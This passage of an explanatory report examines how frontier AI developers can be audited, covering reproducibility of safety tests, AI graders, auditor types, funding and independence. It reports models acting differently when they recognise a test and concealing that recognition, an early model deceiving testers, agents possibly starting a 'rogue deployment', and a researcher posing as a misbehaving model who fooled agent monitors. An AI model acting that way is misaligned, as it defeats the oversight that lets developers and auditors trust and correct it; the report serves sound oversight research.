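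Finally, models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so for now good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Krywko reports that research in August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with staff of AI companies. Newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases in 312 English test runs in which an agent appeared to know that it was in a simulation. These are too few to estimate how much recognising a test changes scores, and there may have been other cases that nobody could detect.

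### Why competent testers disagree

The clearest evidence comes from the three joint exercises of the network of AI safety institutes. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on a benchmark of school mathematics, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. But Singapore got a score of 89.9%, while the Americans got 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

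On a reading test, the British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the Americans at 82.7. This time the gap came from different methods rather than an error. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the others used basic ones. The British score is a better guide to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what the model can do with help. Either score could suit an audit, depending on the claim being checked, but reporting it without the method would mislead readers.

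The next exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran two models on them, and people from each institute graded the answers. A third model graded the same answers, since human grading is slow. The human and AI graders disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the model had given a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader had accepted the warning. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model gave practical advice with some cautions, and the AI grader passed the answer but the human failed it.

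Some of the disagreement is about what should count as harm. The Canadian institute pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a fair test of respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired.

Seah and colleagues report the most recent exercise, in which nine participants tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, but some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. People also disagreed with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two laboratories could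 therefore report different safety rates from identical transcripts. With only 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

Singapore ran most of the models in the language work and the other institutes mainly graded the results, so those tests are better evidence about grading than about whether a second team could reproduce a score. The cybersecurity part of the agent exercise came closer to reproduction. The British, EU and Australian teams agreed on a common baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agents' instructions made no significant difference overall. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard instructions, one model averaged 67.5% on one set of hacking puzzles and 10.5% on another, so a buyer would learn very little from a hacking score reported without its benchmark.

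### Towards a common method

The 2024 exercise led the institutes to discuss writing test plans in advance and agreeing how to report negative results. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out principles that the network's members shared, such as stating the purpose of a test, giving enough detail for others to repeat it, and reporting uncertainty. The members had not settled how to test a whole AI system rather than a model, or how much to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

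In July the network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, published its first common guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that testers define exactly what they are measuring before they begin. They should grade every model's answers in the same way, but may vary the instructions when they want to find each model's best performance. They should also record every change they make and check AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample. This check would help to catch the misleading warnings that Vij and colleagues found.

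However, the guidance covers only automatically graded tests that someone else has written. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. An auditor of a frontier developer needs guidance on all of these, and the incidents of 2026 involved models acting as agents. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST, the American standards agency, has said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI tests are "only beginning to emerge".

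### What other evidence adds

Audits based on such tests alone would be worthless, but auditors can fill some of the gaps with other kinds of evidence, which have different weaknesses. Documents can show which version the developer tested, how hard its staff tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and what has changed since. Staff can explain which results worried them and which tests they no longer trust. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

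Combining evidence helps only when the sources are at least partly independent. If a safety report bases its conclusion on the developer's own benchmark score, an auditor who cites both the report and the score has only one piece of evidence.

Monitoring after release addresses the two problems that are hardest to solve beforehand, the small number of trials and their artificial content. If a million varied real uses produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about three in a million by the rule of three. This assumes that the monitor catches every failure, and if it catches only half, the bound doubles to about six in a million. Chiodo also wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. His objection is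 strongest for rare and severe harms, where even one failure may be unacceptable, so monitoring can't replace testing before release.

### Claims that auditors can already check well

Automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, according to NIST's draft guidance as reported by ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. School mathematics fits this description, and the three institutes' scores on it were between 94.8% and 96.4% once they had corrected their code. Auditors can also compare two versions of a model with similar reliability if they run and grade both in the same way. With a few thousand varied trials, they can estimate an error rate of around 1% on a well-defined task.

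Tests also work well for proving that something can happen. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack, that version can do it, however many attempts it needed. If an agent leaks a password even once, that shows its safeguards can fail. The auditor needs only a reliable record of the run and a check that the result was real.

Proving that something cannot happen is much harder than proving that it can. When a developer says that its model could not help a skilled attacker, an auditor can report who tried and failed to disprove the claim, how long they tried, and what access and computing budget they had. Readers can then judge whether a real attacker would be likely to try harder.

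## Who can carry out the audits?

An auditor of a frontier developer has to test models, read records, interview staff and judge whether the company follows its own rules. No existing kind of organisation does all of this. Nonprofits and government institutes mostly test models, while accounting firms mostly check procedures, so a full audit would probably need several of them working together.

### The field in 2022

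Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed people who audit AI for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was directly relevant to them, and 152 people answered the survey. Only 56 of those had taken part in an audit, so the longer list overstates how many auditors there were. These auditors had worked on systems in fields such as hiring, credit, insurance and social media. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most respondents came from the United States and Europe, and only one auditor replied from each of Africa, Asia and South America.

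These auditors had little influence over the companies they examined. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made. They also published little. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four linked to any results, and several said they had signed confidentiality agreements.

Since then, several governments have set up testing institutes, frontier developers have let some outsiders test unreleased models, and evaluators have begun to agree on shared methods. The auditors' weak position has changed less, because in most cases they still need the company's consent for access.

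### Nonprofit evaluators

METR has done some of the deepest outside work on frontier developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 model evaluations between January 2025 and September 2026. METR carried out eight in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download those models, so METR didn't need permission to test them.

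In February and March 2026, METR assessed how four companies use AI internally, rather than assessing only single models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR looked at whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

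One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that today's models would find the same attack very hard, since they plan in writing that a company can monitor. An evaluator who could only query the model would have struggled to learn either that the monitors had these weaknesses or that today's models would find them hard to exploit.

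METR acknowledges the pilot's limits. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have left partway through without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought the missing material mattered to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

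METR sometimes disagrees with AI companies in public. In May 2026, it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. By December, METR had published its own assessment of the speed-up in AI research at Anthropic.

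METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything. Its 2026 work comes much closer to an audit, but it still has no agreed standard to judge the companies against and no power to make them take part.

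The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that designs and promotes auditing. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Kahn (2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*) that AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to conduct them. As of January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to fund 14 staff and two years of work.

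The AI Evaluator Forum is the group behind the AEF-1 standard on access, and speakers at its public launch came from AVERI, Transluce and universities. A forum like this can help its members ask for the same conditions, so that a developer can't pick the evaluator who demands the least.

Philanthropy can support fairly large organisations. In *Our Funding*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, reports receiving a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that such support is too unpredictable and too small overall for the amount of assessment now needed.

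### Specialist firms

Some testers specialise in one danger. Apollo Research, for example, looks for signs that a model deceives people or pursues hidden aims. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived testers so often. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. Other specialists test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

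Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, offers a broader testing service. It describes itself as the first independent evaluator for the American government's AI institute. Scale says their agreement lets developers of any size have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. This can help developers find faults in their own models, but the results are weak evidence for anyone else because developers can keep bad ones private. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, so Scale has a conflict of interest when it tests models from Meta or Meta's rivals.

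Specialists can find problems that a general auditor would miss, but an expert in viruses has no particular skill in judging whether a company's board gets honest reports. Specialists may also need access to dangerous material, which they have to keep secure.

### Government institutes

Government institutes have access to classified information, which matters most for tests involving weapons and cyberattacks. UK AISI has the most extensive public record of such tests. Its simulated cyberattacks and its work on successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview required skills and computing power that few private testers have.

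Even so, UK AISI thinks the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It sees them as a snapshot of what a model can do and where it is vulnerable, and as a check on companies' claims. An auditor could still certify a narrower claim, such as that a developer ran the tests it promised, but the auditor would need access to the company's records and staff as well as its models.

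The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek's models. Its former name included the word "safety", as did that of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations run by NIST. The consortium is now called the NIST AI Consortium. It focuses on innovation and adoption, and has six groups working on measurement and evaluation. A government can redirect its institute in this way whenever its priorities change, so a country that relies on another country's institute takes a political risk as well as a technical one.

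The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a few of them ran the models in the network's joint exercises, so fewer than ten may be able to audit a frontier developer.

### Accounting and certification firms

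The American accountancy profession formally entered the field in October 2026, when its professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), launched a joint service with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer that specialises in AI. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

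The service combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, a well-established kind of review, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as data security. AIUC-1 is a standard that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Combining the two is sensible because a company can have excellent procedures and a badly behaved agent, or the reverse. But the service covers business risk, which differs from risk to the public. For instance, a customer would want to know whether an agent leaks data, but might never ask whether the developer is guarding an unreleased model properly.

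Other firms certify how an organisation manages AI. The accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation to do this in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Such a certificate can show that a company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, but someone still has to test the models.

Accounting firms have large staffs and long experience of sampling records and handling confidential ones, the two things the nonprofits lack most, but they have less experience of AI models. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from more demand for it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might misuse them, that assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to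 assess everything. She also points out that September's White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies.

Market figures can overstate the supply of independent auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and estimates that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. According to the roadmap, third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market. Only some of those firms are likely to have the skills to examine a frontier developer.

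### Academics, journalists and campaigners

Some of the best-known AI audits happened without the company's cooperation. Journalists at ProPublica analysed a system that scored defendants' risk of reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white ones. Civil liberties groups and university researchers have also tested products from the outside.

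Costanza-Chock and colleagues use the term "third-party audit" only for work like this, done by people who have no contract with the company. By that definition, METR's assessment of the four developers would be a second-party audit. Auditors without a contract can publish freely but usually see only what the public sees. Half of the third-party auditors in their survey lacked the access they needed to data or to technical parts of the system, while none of the companies' internal auditors had this problem.

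Outsiders can also face legal threats. One journalist told the researchers that the biggest barrier was probably American computer crime law, because collecting data automatically from a website often breaks its terms of service. Courts disagreed about whether such research was a crime. Legal protection for good-faith research would therefore increase the number of auditors without requiring a new organisation.

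Publishing seems to help an auditor's reputation. When the survey asked who the best auditors were, every individual whom several respondents named had published at least one audit. Academics can also spend years improving methods that a firm with a deadline would have to take as given, but they rarely have the staff to monitor a developer continuously.

### Which tasks suit public bodies?

Stein and colleagues use "criticality" for the combination of conditions, such as uncertain risks and sensitive information, that were associated with more public auditing in the nine regimes they studied. None of these conditions is easy to measure, so the researchers used rough substitutes, such as government secrecy classifications for sensitivity and the share of technical standards still under development for uncertainty.

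They then turned the pattern into a procedure for deciding who should audit:

1. If the audit is highly critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do it.
2. If not, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most cheaply. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. The government then chooses the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

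A cybersecurity audit of a nuclear power plant is an example of a critical audit. An accident could be catastrophic and the information is restricted, so public bodies judge the evidence and oversee the auditors. Private firms do most audits of radio devices, which are less dangerous and too numerous for a government to test each one.

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in the most dangerous AI tests. A government without enough staff for these tests could appoint outside specialists. Specialists selected by the government have a reason to do good work for the government, while those selected by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient so that the company will hire them again. However, public tendering can be slow.

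The division of labour need not be permanent. In aviation, medical products and some other fields, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies first learned from direct access to companies, then wrote more standardised guidance, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. Their disagreement with Brundage and colleagues, who want private auditors to do most of the work, is therefore partly about timing. Nobody has standard methods for the hardest AI tests yet, which is a reason to involve public bodies now.

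Stein and colleagues estimated how many public staff would be needed to audit AI by taking the number who work on audits in other American industries and scaling it to an AI industry worth $25 billion, its estimated size in the United States in 2024. Medical devices gave 100–200 people, aviation 600–900 and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250–2,000. The estimate deserves caution because the highest figure is 20 times the lowest, the AI industry has grown since 2024, and, as they acknowledge, the size of an industry may not predict how many audits it needs. The figures still suggest that a team of 20 or 30 would be too small.

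### The shortage of auditors

The same study estimates that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. Auditing one company for one threat from each of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list could therefore take up to 48 people if the work ran in parallel, which is more than METR's entire technical staff.

Few people know both AI and auditing, and AI companies can outbid almost anyone for those who know AI. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, describes hiring excellent researchers and engineers as the main limit on its work, and says its fundraising has to keep up with the companies' soaring pay. AVERI's target of $13 million works out at about $460,000 per employee per year, which has to cover all its other costs as well as pay. Even the full amount may not match what a leading researcher could earn at a frontier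 developer.

Higher pay would help auditing organisations most if it attracted people from AI companies. If nonprofits and government institutes only bid against each other for the same people, salaries would rise without adding any auditors. Raising the money without making auditors dependent on the companies is a separate problem. Short grants also make recruitment harder, since a researcher with a secure job has little reason to leave it for one with a year's funding.

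Training can enlarge the pool, though it takes longer. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors was founded in 2023, according to IAPP. It planned to offer training and eventually certification, and hoped to investigate members who broke its standards. IEEE, an engineering association, runs a course in which people practise a complete ethics assessment, taking the roles of lead assessor and subject expert. Such courses teach useful habits for handling evidence and reporting findings, but learning to find a hidden ability in a frontier model also takes practice on real systems.

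Secondments could provide that practice. METR's researcher at Anthropic learned from the inside how a developer's monitoring works, and accountants could spend similar periods with a testing nonprofit or government institute. Staff from AI companies could also work temporarily for auditors, provided they did not examine their own employer or its close competitors. To meet sudden demand, Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and firms, with contracts agreed in advance so they can start quickly.

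Shared software would also save scarce staff time. METR has released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of evaluations, and reports that at least one government unit uses it. An institute that adopts Hawk can spend its engineers' time on designing tests.

The quickest remedy is probably to assemble teams with a mix of skills rather than look for individuals who can do everything. Brundage described a "dream team" to Kahn, with people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security by trying to break in, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. Such a team would still need a leader who understands enough of each field to notice when a test result contradicts the audited company's paperwork.

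## How can auditors stay independent of the companies they examine?

A skilled audit team may still go easy on the company that hired it. In most kinds of auditing, the examined company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, and it may not rehire an auditor who displeases it. In every market for third-party audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). AI developers mostly follow the same pattern. OpenAI, for instance, coordinated the outside tests of its GPT-5 model.

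An auditor's conflict of interest is worse when it has other business with the company it examines. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design. September's White House accord has no rule for handling such conflicts.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is tempted to leave it out of the report. A lenient report keeps the client, whose repeat business is worth V. If somebody later discovers the omission, which happens with probability p, the auditor loses L in fines, reputation and other clients. Honest reporting then pays when

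p × L > V

The invented figures below show how an auditor's choice could change. At first, the client is worth $2 million in future fees, and the auditor has a 5% chance of losing $10 million.

| Arrangement | Chance of being caught (p) | Loss if caught (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Repeat business (V) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays, with few checks | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | No |
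| Someone often repeats the auditor's work | 25% | $10 million | $2.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| A dishonest auditor loses its accreditation | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| An outside body assigns the auditor | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | Yes |

Auditors who are assigned to a company still have some incentive to please it, because it could offer them other work or a job. Penalties are limited by the auditor's assets, since a nonprofit with $5 million can't pay a $50 million penalty. Repeat checks only work if the checker can tell a dishonest finding from an honest mistake.

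Auditors may also be biased unintentionally. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, cutting ties between auditors and clients would do more good than raising fines.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a package of such changes on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court ruling required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

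The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–$300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement with four parts:

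- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central pay.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
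- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the colleges made surprise checks at some of the plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the checks found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the checks. Duflo and colleagues suspect that such figures attracted less attention from the regulator than very low ones would have.

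The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, though auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, readings at plants in the new arrangement were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

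Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

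### How far the result carries over to AI

Every plant in the new arrangement got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons offer hints, though the researchers randomised neither. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently checked another plant they audited. The researchers think the changes depend on each other. Auditors could simply keep the higher pay if nobody checked their work, and plants that chose their own auditors could still look for a lenient one, even with checks. The researchers also warn that the checkers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

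An AI audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment. When the AI safety institutes tested the same model, they got different scores because their methods differed, so a difference between an auditor's score and a checker's would not prove that either had lied. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the exact version tested. Repeat checks would suit automated tests with agreed methods much better than judgements about a company's safety culture.

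Random assignment would also be weaker, because very few organisations can examine a frontier developer. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can test for a particular danger, the developer can cultivate good relations with all three. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients.

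Finally, Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down. If nobody can delay a model's release, more honest audits might not make AI developers any safer. The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that the same auditors report differently when their incentives change, but an 80% reduction in false reports would be too much to expect.

### Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after publishing misleading accounts for years. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

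Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By the simple condition above, Andersen had so much to lose that it should have been honest. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on that client much more than the firm did. Safeguards therefore have to cover the people who do the audit as well as their employer.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Until then, American accountants had largely policed themselves. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. China, however, kept PCAOB inspectors out for years. Listed companies provide most of the PCAOB's money through a compulsory fee. The Act also restricted what other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and it moved the choice of auditor from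 a company's managers to a committee of its board.

These changes made dishonesty easier to catch and raised the penalties for it, and they removed some of the extra business that had tied Andersen to Enron. But the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. Andersen's closure also left four large firms auditing most big companies. Closing another would leave those companies with very little choice, so the threat of closure is now less credible. AI auditing would start with the same problem because few organisations are qualified to do it.

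### Who else could pay for AI audits?

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat arrangement. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers then couldn't reward lenient auditors with more work or drop strict ones. Repeat checks would be a sensible addition, and repeating a fifth of the tests at the same price would raise the cost of testing by about a fifth.

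The clearinghouse would probably take years to set up, since Congress would have to act and the auditors would need accreditation. Its fee is also voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad report could stay out unless customers or the law required an audit. The Federation worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight would be exposed to some of that influence too, and whoever controlled it could assign friendly auditors to favoured companies.

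Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Developers would still pay for their audits. To protect independence, they would add standard contract terms, so that developers could not shop around for an easy audit, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Inspecting a sample of audits would cost the new body much less than paying for all of them. But it would need legal backing, and it would have to recruit many of its staff from the firms it oversees.

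Evaluators can refuse developers' money without waiting for a new law, as METR already does. But METR still needs the companies' goodwill to get access, and that need can influence an evaluator much as a fee would. Evaluators who refuse fees must also find donors. The Decoder reports that the donors to AVERI, Miles Brundage's think tank, include employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, but some may also own shares that would lose value after a damning audit.

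In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, researcher and blogger Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) says he thinks this problem affects most of the field. He describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if oil companies and their investors had the same ties to an environmental watchdog. These ties could make evaluators' findings harder for outsiders to trust, though they do not show that any finding was wrong, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Publishing donors' stakes in AI companies would be an easy first step.

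Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. They could commission audits themselves and recover the cost through premiums. This could happen fairly quickly for ordinary business risks, where AIUC already combines insurance with a standard for AI agents. But insurers care less about losses they don't cover, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments whether they may exclude AI risks. An insurer that would pay out at most $50 million also has little reason to look for a danger that could cost the public billions. Insurers also have ties to evaluators. For example, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer.

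Public funding would remove auditors' commercial tie to developers, and an existing government institute could start commissioning audits within its budget. But a minister who disliked the findings could cut that budget. Tech Policy Press describes a compromise, a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as good security and a record of finding faults in AI systems. Its management of the fund would also reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. No single developer could then punish an auditor by withholding a fee, although if contributions were voluntary, several developers together could stop contributing and leave the fund empty.

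A compulsory levy on developers would solve that problem, as the PCAOB's fee does for accounting. If an outside body also assigned the auditors and their work was rechecked, the system would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. It would also take the longest to arrange, so for now evaluators' main options are to refuse developers' fees, disclose their other ties and publish the terms they work under.

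### Evaluators inside the company

Putting evaluators inside a company gives them more evidence but also makes them more dependent on the company. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the government, and the plants cannot turn them away. An AI developer, by contrast, can end an embedded evaluation or decline to repeat it.

In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had promised to admit such evaluators, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, were among them. The letter sets five conditions:

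- **Independence.** AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, give it other significant business, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator controls what its report says.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy or security.
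- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk staff see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and should be able to talk to employees one to one.

The conditions would cost a developer little money but take away much of its control. Protection from retaliation most directly addresses auditors' dependence on repeat business. The letter calls for funding that continues after bad findings but does not say who should provide it.

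In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that meets some of the conditions. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it will give an unredacted report to a board safety committee at OpenAI's parent foundation. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides what they see. OpenAI can also request redactions of any non-public information, which is broader than the letter allows. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

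OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots as voluntary work with credible partners but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have the right to describe their limits, which helps readers judge the reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential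 to Apollo's own four-month project.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard, which the letter cites as an example of suitable terms, has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses recent employees and people with a job offer. For example, METR's assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, but the correct answer to the employment question was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

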